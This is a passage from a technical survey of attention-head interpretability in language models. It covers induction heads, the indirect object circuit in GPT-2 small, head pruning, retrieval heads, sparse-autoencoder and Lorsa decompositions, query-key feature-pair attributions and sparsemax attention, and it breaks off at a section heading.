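Language models predict tokens late in a text better than early ones because they have more context to draw on. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, called this in-context learning and measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. They proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning.

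Researchers identified induction heads by giving models a sequence of random tokens twice, so that knowledge of language would not help them predict the repeat. A head qualified if it attended to the token that had followed the current token the first time and its output raised that token's score.

Across 34 models, induction heads and in-context learning appeared together early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In-context learning, measured as a difference in loss, rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, a unit of prediction error. The timing alone is weak evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning, since both could depend on a more general ability to combine heads across layers. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous token, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer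 models normally show little in-context learning, but they developed it with this change.

In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues considered the evidence only suggestive for small models with feed-forward layers, and they did not run ablations on their full-scale models.

Olsson and colleagues showed that induction heads in a model with 13 billion parameters can do more than copy. When a text repeated a sentence in English, French and German, one head attended to the matching word in another language. On their measures, this head scored 0.85 for attending to the right place on repeated random tokens but only 0.20 for copying, while a head that copied literally scored 0.75 for attention and 0.89 for copying. The two heads' attention patterns thus followed the same rule, but the heads used the attended tokens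 differently. They suspected that later layers process the translation head's output further.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) has since removed all induction heads from larger models that had to predict synthetic sequences. Performance fell to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and dropped sharply but stayed above chance in one with 3 billion. Removing the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

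Removing only the clearest examples of a type of head can make that type seem unimportant. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated the five heads with the strongest induction pattern in each of several models. This removed only 4.7 percent of the benefit from repetition in GPT-2-medium and 3.6 percent in GPT-2-large, which the paper attributes to compensation. Removing a community of 184 related heads from GPT-2-large eliminated all of the benefit, compared with 20 to 24 percent for control groups. But it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 120. A model that damaged would fail at most tasks, so the result is weak evidence about induction in particular.

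In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that, in a simplified transformer, movement along only three dimensions of the parameter space accounts for the appearance of an induction head. The training time needed for the head to appear grows with the square of the context length.

### The indirect object circuit

In the best-known analysis of how heads work together, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to". The model, which has 144 heads, gave "Mary" a higher score than "John" in 99.3 percent of such sentences, by 3.56 on average. They traced this result to 26 heads in seven classes.

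| Class | Attends from | Attends to | Function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token heads | "went" | first "John" | Mark "went" as following "John" |
| Induction heads | second "John" | "went" | Signal that "John" is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Duplicate-token heads | second "John" | first "John" | The same |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | last word | second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
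| Name movers (3) | last word | "Mary" | Raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers (2) | last word | "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers (8) | last word | varies | Raise the score of "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first using path patching to find the heads that directly affected the two names' scores, then examining those heads' attention patterns. The name movers gave "Mary" an average weight of 0.59, which suggested that they copy the name they attend to.

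Two tests supported the idea that name movers copy the names they attend to. The more a name mover attended to a name, the more its output favoured that name, with a correlation above 0.81. Wang and colleagues also passed the vectors of names through each head's value-output matrix, as if the head attended to nothing else. The name was among the five most favoured tokens more than 95 percent of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

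The negative name movers show why the second test is necessary. They attend to the same names, but their value-output matrices reverse the effect. A reader with only the heatmaps would think they helped produce the answer, when they worked against it. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

They next looked for what makes the name movers attend to "Mary", and found four heads, called S-inhibition heads, that alter the name movers' queries. When they patched the output of these four heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

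The heads that detect the repetition mostly pass on where the first "John" stood, and hardly anything about who it was. This was surprising because a heatmap with a dark square linking the second "John" to the first suggests that the head copies the name. Wang and colleagues tested this by patching in outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, which had less than 8 percent of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching in outputs that signalled a different position had at least 88 percent of that effect. The circuit's induction heads also do this instead of predicting the next token, so a head's function in a particular task can differ from its usual one.

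Replacing every head outside the circuit with its average output preserved 87 percent of the difference in score between the names. But a smaller circuit without the negative and backup name movers did about as well, so a high percentage doesn't prove that the circuit is complete. In a search for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the original difference. Some of what GPT-2 small does in this task therefore remains unexplained, and the analysis also left out the feed-forward layers.

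The circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer "John" in 23.4 percent of cases. When the added sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4 percent.

Anyone testing whether an AI agent can discover circuits should now choose one less famous than the indirect object identification circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes this circuit, apparently from published accounts. GPT-5 wrongly claims that the S-inhibition heads lower the score of "John" directly, when they act through the name movers' attention.

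### Heads that take over

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the difference in score fell by only 5 percent, although they had expected the model to fail. They ran path patching again on the damaged model and found eight heads that now supplied the answer.

These backup heads would have been hard to find from their attention patterns. Before the ablation, four of them resembled name movers, but two attended equally to "Mary" and "John", one attended mostly to the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads resulted from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network and so favors networks that have backup components.

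Path patching shows that the name movers matter, because it measures a head's direct contribution while the other heads keep their original inputs. The ablation alone would suggest that they hardly matter.

Redundancy can hide the importance of a group of heads when they are removed one at a time, even if they don't divide clearly into primary heads and backups. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) examined a transformer with an accuracy of 0.84 on a test task. Removing each of four heads alone reduced accuracy to 0.83, 0.81, 0.77 and 0.60, losses that total 0.37. Removing all four together reduced it by 0.69, to 0.15. Removing four other heads from the same layer left accuracy at 0.85.

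### How many heads a model needs

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) set individual heads to zero, one at a time, in a large English-French translation model. Translation quality changed significantly for only 8 of the encoder's 96 heads, and in four of those cases it improved. They then removed heads cumulatively, starting with those that a gradient-based score rated least important. The translation model could lose about 20 percent of its heads without noticeable harm, and BERT about 40 percent. Performance dropped sharply when more were removed, so many heads that seemed dispensable individually could not all be removed together.

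Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, asked whether the heads that matter are also the ones with readable patterns. They sorted the 48 encoder heads of smaller translation models by these criteria:

- **Positional heads** give their largest weight to a neighbouring word on the same side at least 90 percent of the time.
- **Syntactic heads** link grammatically related words at least 10 percent more accurately than always picking the most common distance between them.
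- **Rare-word heads** attend to the least frequent words in a sentence.

The comparison with a fixed distance matters because related words are often neighbours. In an English-Russian model, the best head found a verb's object 78 percent of the time, while always picking the word at a fixed distance found it 41 percent of the time. For a noun's adjective, the figures were 74 and 72 percent, so a heatmap that seems to show the link between noun and adjective may show only distance.

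Voita and colleagues then gave each head a gate and trained the model further with a penalty for every open gate. They removed 38 of the 48 heads, which lowered the BLEU score by only 0.15, and the heads with identifiable functions were removed last. With 17 heads left, the model still had every function they had identified.

Voita and colleagues found that positional heads were largely the same heads that relevance propagation ranked highest, and that they were among the last that pruning removed. Their largest attention weight averaged over 0.8, so these heads were both important and concentrated in their attention. The rare-word head was the exception, because it was the most important head in the first layer even though its largest weights were low. Some later accounts reverse the finding about positional heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and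 Zheng, 2026), for example, cites Voita and colleagues for the claim that these heads were among the least important.

Because the encoder kept training during pruning, functions could move between heads. For example, some positional heads also began to track grammar. The experiment shows which functions translation needs, but it is less reliable evidence of which heads performed them in the original model.

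*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds in a simplified theoretical model that roughly one head per hidden feature is enough. Surplus heads must still put their attention weight somewhere, so a large weight in a randomly chosen head may be noise.

### Retrieval heads in long texts

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, studied how models find a fact in a long text. They inserted a sentence, the "needle", into up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question about it. A head scored a hit whenever its most attended token lay in the needle and was also the token the model was generating:

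retrieval score = needle tokens the head hit / all needle tokens

They averaged this score over about 600 tests for each model, in four model families with sizes from 6 billion to at least 34 billion parameters. Only 3 to 6 percent of heads scored above 0.1, and 45 to 73 percent scored zero. Fine-tuned versions of a model had nearly the same retrieval heads as the original, with a correlation above 0.8 between their scores.

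Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5 percent of the total, lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50, while masking random heads lowered scores much less. With the highest-scoring heads masked, one model answered a question about the best thing to do in San Francisco with an invented trip to the beach instead of the text's recommendation, a sandwich in Dolores Park. Masking fewer heads often produced incomplete answers, as if each head had supplied part of the sentence.

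Masking retrieval heads also hurt performance on ordinary tasks. On questions about recent news articles, it lowered F1 by 9.2 percent in one condition and 23.1 percent in another. It made answers worse when the model wrote out its reasoning step by step, but had little effect when the model answered directly, probably because the model then relied on knowledge in its feed-forward layers.

This strongly supports reading these heads' attention patterns, since Wu and colleagues chose the heads by their patterns before testing them by ablation. The patterns also helped to distinguish between errors. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, but when it copied the wrong passage, they attended to that passage. However, the score counts only word-for-word copying, so it can't detect a head that retrieves a fact the model then paraphrases. *From Interpretability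 to Performance* (2026) starts from the same score to try to improve models' use of long texts.

### Receiver heads in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for the sentences that steer the rest of the chain. They used DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten difficult mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

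For each head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention that each sentence received from all sentences at least four places later. Most heads spread this attention fairly evenly, but some concentrated it on a few sentences, and they called these receiver heads. A head's degree of concentration was fairly consistent between two halves of the problems (r = 0.67). The 16 most concentrated heads tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. But the correlation was 0.45 for randomly selected heads, so much of this agreement isn't specific to receiver heads.

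The favoured sentences mostly made plans, expressed doubt or checked earlier work. To test whether they mattered, Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 continuations with each sentence and compared them with 100 in which the model wrote something else at that point. Sentences that received more attention from receiver heads tended to have larger effects on what followed, but the correlation was only 0.22.

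Removing receiver heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, which shows that the heads matter but not that the sentences they attend to matter. Bogdan and colleagues tested the sentences more directly by blocking all attention to one sentence, in every head and layer, and measuring the change in later sentences. The effects correlated at 0.20 with those of rewriting the sentence, and at 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. A low correlation is partly expected, because rewriting a sentence also changes everything that follows from it. Even so, a receiver head's heatmap is better for choosing which sentences to test than for deciding which ones determined the answer.

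### How often a readable pattern survived

Most heads named for a readable pattern turned out to matter when researchers intervened on enough of them together. This holds for positional, syntactic, induction and retrieval heads, and more weakly for receiver heads. These heads aren't a representative sample, though, because most heads in these models have no name, and papers are less likely to report heads that have a readable pattern but no effect.

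How much a successful result proves also depends on whether researchers interpret attention patterns before or after measuring the heads' effects. Wang and colleagues selected heads by their effects and then interpreted the patterns, so their work can't show how many similar patterns have no effect. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) also selected heads by effect, using patching in five models to find those that drive hallucinations and those that resist them, but it then ablated both kinds on 500 held-out examples. Removing the driving heads reduced hallucinations, removing the resisting heads increased them, and removing random heads changed little. These results confirm the heads' roles, but they don't confirm any interpretation of the heads' attention heatmaps.

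When a readable attention pattern misled researchers, the heatmap usually still showed correctly where the head attended. Researchers misjudged either what the head took from that position, as with the negative name movers and the heads that pass on a position instead of a name, or whether the model needed the head.

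## Which internal features make a head attend where it does?

The match between a query and a key is a single number, so researchers can't tell from it which of the many kinds of information in the two vectors produced the match. Patching whole heads in the indirect object circuit revealed which heads influence where the name movers attend, but less about what information those heads send. To find that out, researchers have to split the vectors into features, directions that each represent one recognisable property.

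### Features and sparse autoencoders

A network's vectors seem to represent far more properties than they have entries. This can work because only a few properties apply at any one position, so their directions can overlap slightly without much confusion. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such directions from examples. It rewrites each vector x as

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b + error

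Here d₁ is the direction of the first feature, f₁ is its strength at this position, and b is a constant vector. Strengths are never negative, and nearly all of them are zero. Training keeps both the error and the number of active features low. The autoencoder gets no labels, so researchers name the features afterwards by reading the texts in which each one is strongest.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied sparse autoencoders to the outputs of attention layers. They joined the outputs of all the heads in a layer into one long vector, so each feature's direction has one slice per head. Each slice's length, as a share of the total, estimates how much its head contributes to the feature.

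| Model and layer | Active features per token | Loss recovered | Interpretable features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small, layer 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% |
| Gemma-2B, layer 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

"Loss recovered" compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from replacing the layer's output with zeros. The last column is based on the researchers' own judgement of 30 features per layer.

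Many of the features had a narrower function than any head. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features rather than one, each for a particular next token, such as "board" when "black" appears again in a text that has already mentioned a blackboard.

The features also explained part of the indirect object circuit. Earlier work had shown that some heads pass on where the first "John" appeared, but not how that information is encoded. Kissane and colleagues removed features from the output of layer 5 one at a time. The three that mattered most responded to repeated names that had earlier appeared before or after "and". This suggested that the signal encodes which side of "and" the name was on, rather than its position in the sentence.

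They tested the idea without the autoencoder by patching in the outputs of layers 5 and 6 from other sentences. Outputs from sentences with different names and added filler, but with the repeated name on the same side of "and", preserved 93 percent of the score difference between the two names, relative to zeroing those outputs. Outputs from sentences that differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and" preserved 43 percent.

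### One head, several jobs

For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues examined the ten features the head contributed to most. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, so about 90 percent of heads seem to do at least two different things. One head in layer 10 copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also helps to complete web addresses. Ablating this head affected both tasks more than ablating any other head in the layer.

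Conversely, several heads can share one job. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, use the term attention superposition when heads have several jobs and also share them. They hypothesize that a layer performs more attention operations than it has heads, so a head takes part in several operations and an operation can be spread over several heads. Finding a head with several jobs isn't enough to establish this hypothesis. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other ways a head can end up with several jobs, for instance when a layer has room for all its features but their directions don't line up with individual heads.

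If the hypothesis is right, a head's heatmap combines the attention patterns of several operations, so a dark square may come from an operation that is irrelevant to the prediction being studied. Adding up the heatmaps of several heads doesn't solve this, because each one includes its own unrelated operations.

He and colleagues tried to separate the operations by training a replacement for each attention layer, which they call low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. It takes the same input as the original layer and learns to predict its output, but it has far more heads and each one is much simpler:

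- In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 replacement heads stand in for 12 original ones, and only the 64 most active contribute at any token.
- In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 stand in for 32, and 128 contribute.
- Each replacement head reads one number from every position and writes along one direction.

The last restriction makes a replacement head easy to read. Its activation is the sum, over earlier tokens, of attention weight times that one number, so each token has a single signed contribution. An attention sink with a near-zero value therefore contributes almost nothing, even if its attention weight is high.

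In Pythia-160M, about half of the replacement heads corresponded mainly to one original head, a quarter to two and the rest to three or more. The paper's main text gives a lower share for those spread over several heads, about 25 percent. One replacement head performs induction only for the word "you", and two original heads share its work almost equally. Its queries depend on features for the current word, such as "thank", and its keys on features for "the previous word was 'thank'" together with "the current word is 'you'".

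Arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B shows more clearly how such units combine. For the prompt "36+62=", three replacement heads retrieve the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and another to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. Three more heads narrow the second number to 62 in the same way. An ordinary heatmap would correctly show attention from the equals sign to both numbers, but not how the model represents them.

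In one comparison, Lorsa left 11.3 percent of the variance in the original output unexplained. Fixing its query and key matrices to those of the original layer raised this to 12.4 percent, which suggests that the separate operations need somewhat different matching rules from the original heads. Sparse autoencoders generally left less unexplained, but their task is easier because they reconstruct their own input.

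Lorsa is less successful at isolating why a head attends where it does. Groups of 64 or 128 replacement heads share one set of query and key matrices, because giving each head a smaller set of its own made the predictions much worse. Early attempts by He and colleagues to find replacement heads that feed into one another's queries or keys also failed. Most of the replacement heads were inactive. Even so, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, now offers graphs of Qwen3-1.7B that combine Lorsa with a similar replacement for the feed-forward layers.

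### Splitting an attention score into feature pairs

The output of a head says little about why it attended, and Kissane and colleagues listed this among the limits of their work. The attention score is easier to split up than one might expect, because before softmax it is linear in the vector on each side. Suppose the vectors at the two positions are sums of features:

- receiving position: x = Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ
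- supplying position: y = Σⱼ bⱼwⱼ

With W = W_QᵀW_K, the head's query-key matrix, the score before scaling is

xᵀWy = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀWwⱼ)

Each term belongs to one pair of features and is the product of three numbers: the strength of the query-side feature, the strength of the key-side feature, and how well this head matches the two. The match depends only on the head and the two features' directions, so it is the same in every text.

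As an illustration, take a head that is looking for a name after the word "Aunt".

| Query-side feature (strength) | Key-side feature (strength) | Match | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| aunt or uncle (2) | name of an aunt (3) | 1 | 6 |
| aunt or uncle (2) | first name (1) | −0.5 | −1 |
| a name comes next (1) | name of an aunt (3) | 0 | 0 |
| a name comes next (1) | first name (1) | 2 | 2 |

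The total is 7 before scaling.

Softmax compares keys, so a term helps explain why the head chose one position over another only if it differs between them. Suppose another position has the feature "name of an aunt" at the same strength but lacks "first name". Its total is 6, all from the same pair. The 6 is equal at both positions, so the choice between them comes from the −1 and the 2, though the 6 does explain why the head prefers either position to a word like "visiting". A term that is equal for all keys has no effect on the weights, whatever its size, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor. The constant vector b produces such terms on the key side. On the query side, it is paired with different features at different keys, so it can give the head a preference for certain tokens that doesn't depend on the query's features.

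Real vectors also include an error, which adds more terms. If 20 features are active on each side, there are 400 feature pairs. Counting the constant and the error on each side gives 22 × 22, or 484 terms.

### Filling in attribution graphs

This decomposition was needed because Anthropic's attribution graphs don't explain why each head attended where it did. An attribution graph traces an output back through the features that led to it, with an edge for each effect of one feature on another. The researchers hold the attention patterns fixed at their values from the run under study, as they explain in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online series of interpretability papers. This makes the direct effects between features linear, so they can be added together, but it also means that the graph takes the attention patterns as given.

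For some prompts, that omits the main point. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the original graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output. The graph shows that the model copied the name and leaves open how it found the right word to copy. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, concede that for many prompts this gap made the graphs useless. Their remedy, which *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had tried in a simpler form, is to explain the attention scores as well:

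1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer.
2. For each edge between features at different positions, calculate how much each head contributed to it.
3. For the heads that contributed most, split the attention score into feature pairs and list the pairs by size.

A head's contribution to an edge is

aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀ O V vₛ) × attention weight

where aₛ and aₜ are the strengths of the source and target features, vₛ and vₜ are their directions, and V and O are the head's value and output matrices. The features at every layer keep this calculation manageable. If an edge could skip five layers of 32 heads each, there would be over 33 million ways to choose one head per layer.

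In the "Sally" example, the heads that carry the name combine two rules, one for attending to any name and one for attending to names of aunts and uncles. The information that "Sally" is the name of an aunt or uncle reaches that token through other heads, whose scores come mainly from "first name" features on the query side and "title before a name" features on the key side. This is the familiar induction mechanism, described in more detail. A head that copies information from the previous token may match on more than position, although Kamath and colleagues left the role of position for later work.

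They then weakened the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads compute their attention scores, leaving the values that these heads copy unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead, so the features mattered through their effect on where the heads attended. The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads, because later heads compensated for the ones that stopped attending. When they held the attention of the remaining heads fixed, intervening on fewer than half as many heads was enough.

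One head can match on several things at once. For example, when the earlier text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", "Mary" features on the query side match "token after 'Mary'" features on the key side. Separately, "name of aunt or uncle" features on the query side match "name of aunt or uncle" features on the key side. The cross terms between the two pairs are weak.

### When the match is the answer

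In the "Sally" example, attention retrieves a word that the model needs. In another example, the decision takes place in the attention score itself. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the banana's color and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

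The color's position attends to "banana" through two sets of heads. In one set, which the researchers call concordance heads, "yellow" and "banana" features raise the attention score, while "red" and "banana" features lower it. In the discordance heads, these effects are reversed. When the concordance heads attend to "banana", they pass on a feature meaning roughly "plausible property", and when the discordance heads do, they pass on one meaning roughly "discordant statement". That feature leads to the answer. Much the same features at "banana" feed into both results, so a graph with fixed attention patterns can't explain why the answers differ.

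To test this, the researchers weakened one "yellow" feature and strengthened one "red" feature in the queries of these heads. Attention to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums. For "18+5=23?", query-side features for numbers five apart match "5" on the key side, again without clear signs that the model first calculates 23.

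Two other cases turned on features that nobody could read off a heatmap:

- **Antonyms.** When the model gives "grand" as the opposite of "petit", the relevant heads match "opposite" features on the query side, and "adjective" features on the key side also matter. Weakening the "opposite" features made the model offer synonyms of "petit".
- **Multiple choice.** Asked when World War II ended, the model attends to option B because of "correct answer" features at 1945. The heads have a standing preference for such features, which grows stronger when the context calls for a choice among options. Experiments that weakened these features at B and added them at A or C supported this account.

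These are selected examples from one model, and a head that checks colors in one prompt may do something else in the next. The method also explains attention scores rather than the weights shown in a heatmap, so to find out why a head preferred one position, a researcher may need to know what lowered the scores of the others. For now, that requires searching the lists by hand. In the multiple-choice example, large error terms hid how the model had computed the "correct answer" features. In many models, position enters through the query-key calculation instead of the residual stream, so feature pairs alone don't capture its effect.

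### Looking for matches without a dictionary

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, find query-key features without training an autoencoder. The researcher chooses a property in advance, and the comparison between keys that softmax makes becomes part of the method:

1. Collect queries, each with one key that shares the property and one that doesn't, keeping everything else as similar as possible.
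2. Average the products of query and key entries over the matching pairs, and separately over the mismatched pairs.
3. Subtract one average from the other. What the two kinds of pair have in common cancels.
4. Find the few directions that account for nearly all of the remaining matrix. These give a small subspace on the query side and another on the key side.

In a small artificial task with two known properties, the method recovered the right number of directions for each property as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. When it didn't, the head compressed them into shared directions and the estimates became unreliable.

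Lee and colleagues then studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B that pick out items of a requested category, such as fruits, from a list. Each of five categories corresponded to a single direction. To test these directions, they took the keys of two items, one from the requested category and one from another, and swapped their components in the five-dimensional subspace that the directions span, leaving the rest of both keys unchanged. Much of the attention moved to the item from the other category, far more than when they used a random subspace of the same size. Some attention stayed on the original item, so these heads also match on something outside this subspace.

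The other example is a prompt that places nine objects in nine lettered boxes, followed by the question of which box holds the jam. A head can find the box by order (the jam came second, so it is in the second box) or by the word "jam" itself. In Llama, where each key has 128 dimensions, order took up two or three directions and the word took up nine or ten. Swapping either component alone moved part of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it.

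The subspaces also divide each score into a part due to order, a part due to the word and a remainder. In one prompt, the word contributed more than order to a head's scores, and both added something to the scores of wrong boxes. This is easy to miss after softmax has concentrated the weight on the right box. The remainder was still visible, and the method doesn't show what it contains. The method finds a feature such as order only if the researcher thinks to test for it.

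Neurons may offer another way to avoid a trained dictionary. Researchers turned to autoencoders largely because single neurons in the feed-forward layers seemed to mix unrelated concepts, but several 2026 studies dispute that they do. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. Cammarata's informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases.

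These results concern neurons and don't solve the problem of attention heads with several jobs, but they could still help to explain attention scores. The residual stream is a plain sum, so splitting a score by neuron would leave no reconstruction error, though the heads' outputs would need splitting by other means. The lists of neurons might be very long. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons at each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

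### What the reconstruction leaves out

The usual scores for autoencoders overstate how well they reconstruct activations. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.4 when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and 5.0 when zeros replace them. The score, called loss recovered, is 1 − 0.4/2.0, or 80 percent. If zeros had raised the loss to 11.0, the same reconstruction would score 95 percent. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting just one of the best autoencoders of the time into the residual stream usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

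He et al. found that Lorsa and sparse autoencoders tend to make errors on the same tokens and in similar directions. The missing part is therefore not random noise, and training a different dictionary may not recover what the first one missed.

Reconstruction error does less harm if researchers keep it in the calculation. Kamath and colleagues include it as a separate term, so the terms still sum to the true score and a large unexplained part is visible. Kissane and colleagues also left the error in place while they removed features, so the effects they measured didn't come from poor reconstruction. Neither precaution shows what the error does. If removing only the error redirects a head's attention, the list of feature pairs is missing something the head depends on.

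### When the dictionary shapes the explanation

The same attention score can be divided among features in more than one way. In the worked example, a different autoencoder might represent the whole key-side vector by one feature, "Aunt Sally", instead of two, "name of an aunt" and "first name". The contributions would then be 5 and 2. They would still sum to 7, but neither is negative, so we would no longer see that something about this position lowered its score.

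Readable features are weak evidence that a dictionary has found the units the network itself uses. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that sparse autoencoders and other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing any finding against explicit alternatives. One such test is to repeat the analysis on a random network. An explanation that looks equally good there is weak evidence about the trained model.

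It is better to use the dictionary to form a hypothesis and then test it without the dictionary, as in the experiment with "alongside", so that the result doesn't depend on the features being correct. Kissane and colleagues did this with two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small. From the features, they hypothesized that one head specializes in cases where at least two tokens in a row have occurred before. They then changed a token in real examples of this kind so that only one still matched. That head's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head's remained at 0.43.

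### Strong features and influential ones

A property can also be prominent in a vector without being important to the computation. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several properties of their inputs and tried to give each the same role in the task. The networks learned all of the properties equally well but represented some much more strongly, and these tended to be the ones that were simpler or learned earlier.

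This representation bias affects autoencoders in particular. Training minimizes their reconstruction error, and capturing a strong feature reduces that error more than capturing a weak one. A complex property that the network represents weakly may therefore end up in the error term, even if a head relies on it.

Splitting the score into pairs partly guards against overlooking weak features, because strength is only one of the factors in each term. In the worked example, "name of an aunt" is three times as strong as "first name", but it contributes nothing when paired with "a name comes next", while "first name" contributes 2. Ranking the features at that position by strength alone would have picked the wrong one for that pair. Splitting the score doesn't help if the weak feature is missing from the dictionary.

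Only an intervention can show whether a feature's role matches its strength, and what it proves depends on how it is done. Amplifying a feature far beyond its normal range may change the output simply because the vector has become unusual, so the banana result is stronger evidence because the answer flipped even at moderate settings. Lee and colleagues avoided extreme values by exchanging components between two keys in the same text, and their control with random subspaces of equal size shows that the effect depends on which components are exchanged. But changing a key can't reveal what the head copies, and changing the residual stream for every model component at once can't separate the effect on attention from other effects. The "Sally" test comes closest to showing why a head attends where it does, because it altered one feature only where the heads compute their scores and then traced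 the effect to the model's answer.

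## Can a model be built so that its attention explains it?

The methods described so far interpret the attention weights of a finished model. Researchers have also tried to build or train models whose attention weights need less interpretation. Most of these designs force something to zero, such as attention weights, input words or the network's parameters. How much influence a zero rules out depends on where in the network it is.

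### Attention weights of exactly zero

Softmax gives every item a positive weight, so a heatmap of a long text has many faint words that may or may not matter. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed a replacement that can give exact zeros. Sparsemax picks the valid set of weights (none negative, summing to 1) that lies closest to the scores. In practice it subtracts one threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero:

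- weight: αⱼ = max(0, sⱼ − τ)
- threshold: τ = (sum of the k highest scores − 1) / k

Here k is the number of items that get a positive weight. It is the largest k for which 1 + k × (the kth highest score) exceeds the sum of the k highest scores. Any item that scores at least 1 below the top item gets zero weight.

| Scores | Softmax weights | Sparsemax weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1, 0) | (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) | (1, 0, 0) |
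| (1.2, 1, 0) | (0.47, 0.39, 0.14) | (0.6, 0.4, 0) |

The zeros did not reduce accuracy in Martins and Astudillo's experiment, which used 570,000 pairs of sentences to train and test models that judged whether one sentence implies the other. A recurrent model scored 82.20 percent with sparsemax, 82.08 with softmax and 80.99 without attention. In one pair, the first sentence described a boy on a camel making a phone call in a crowd, and the second said that a boy was riding an animal. Only the words "rides", "on" and "camel" in the first sentence received any weight. Martins and Astudillo considered this selection more interpretable, but they supported the claim with examples and did not test it. The weights also applied to the states of a recurrent network, so the vector at "camel" contained information about earlier words too.

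### Sparse attention over mixed vectors

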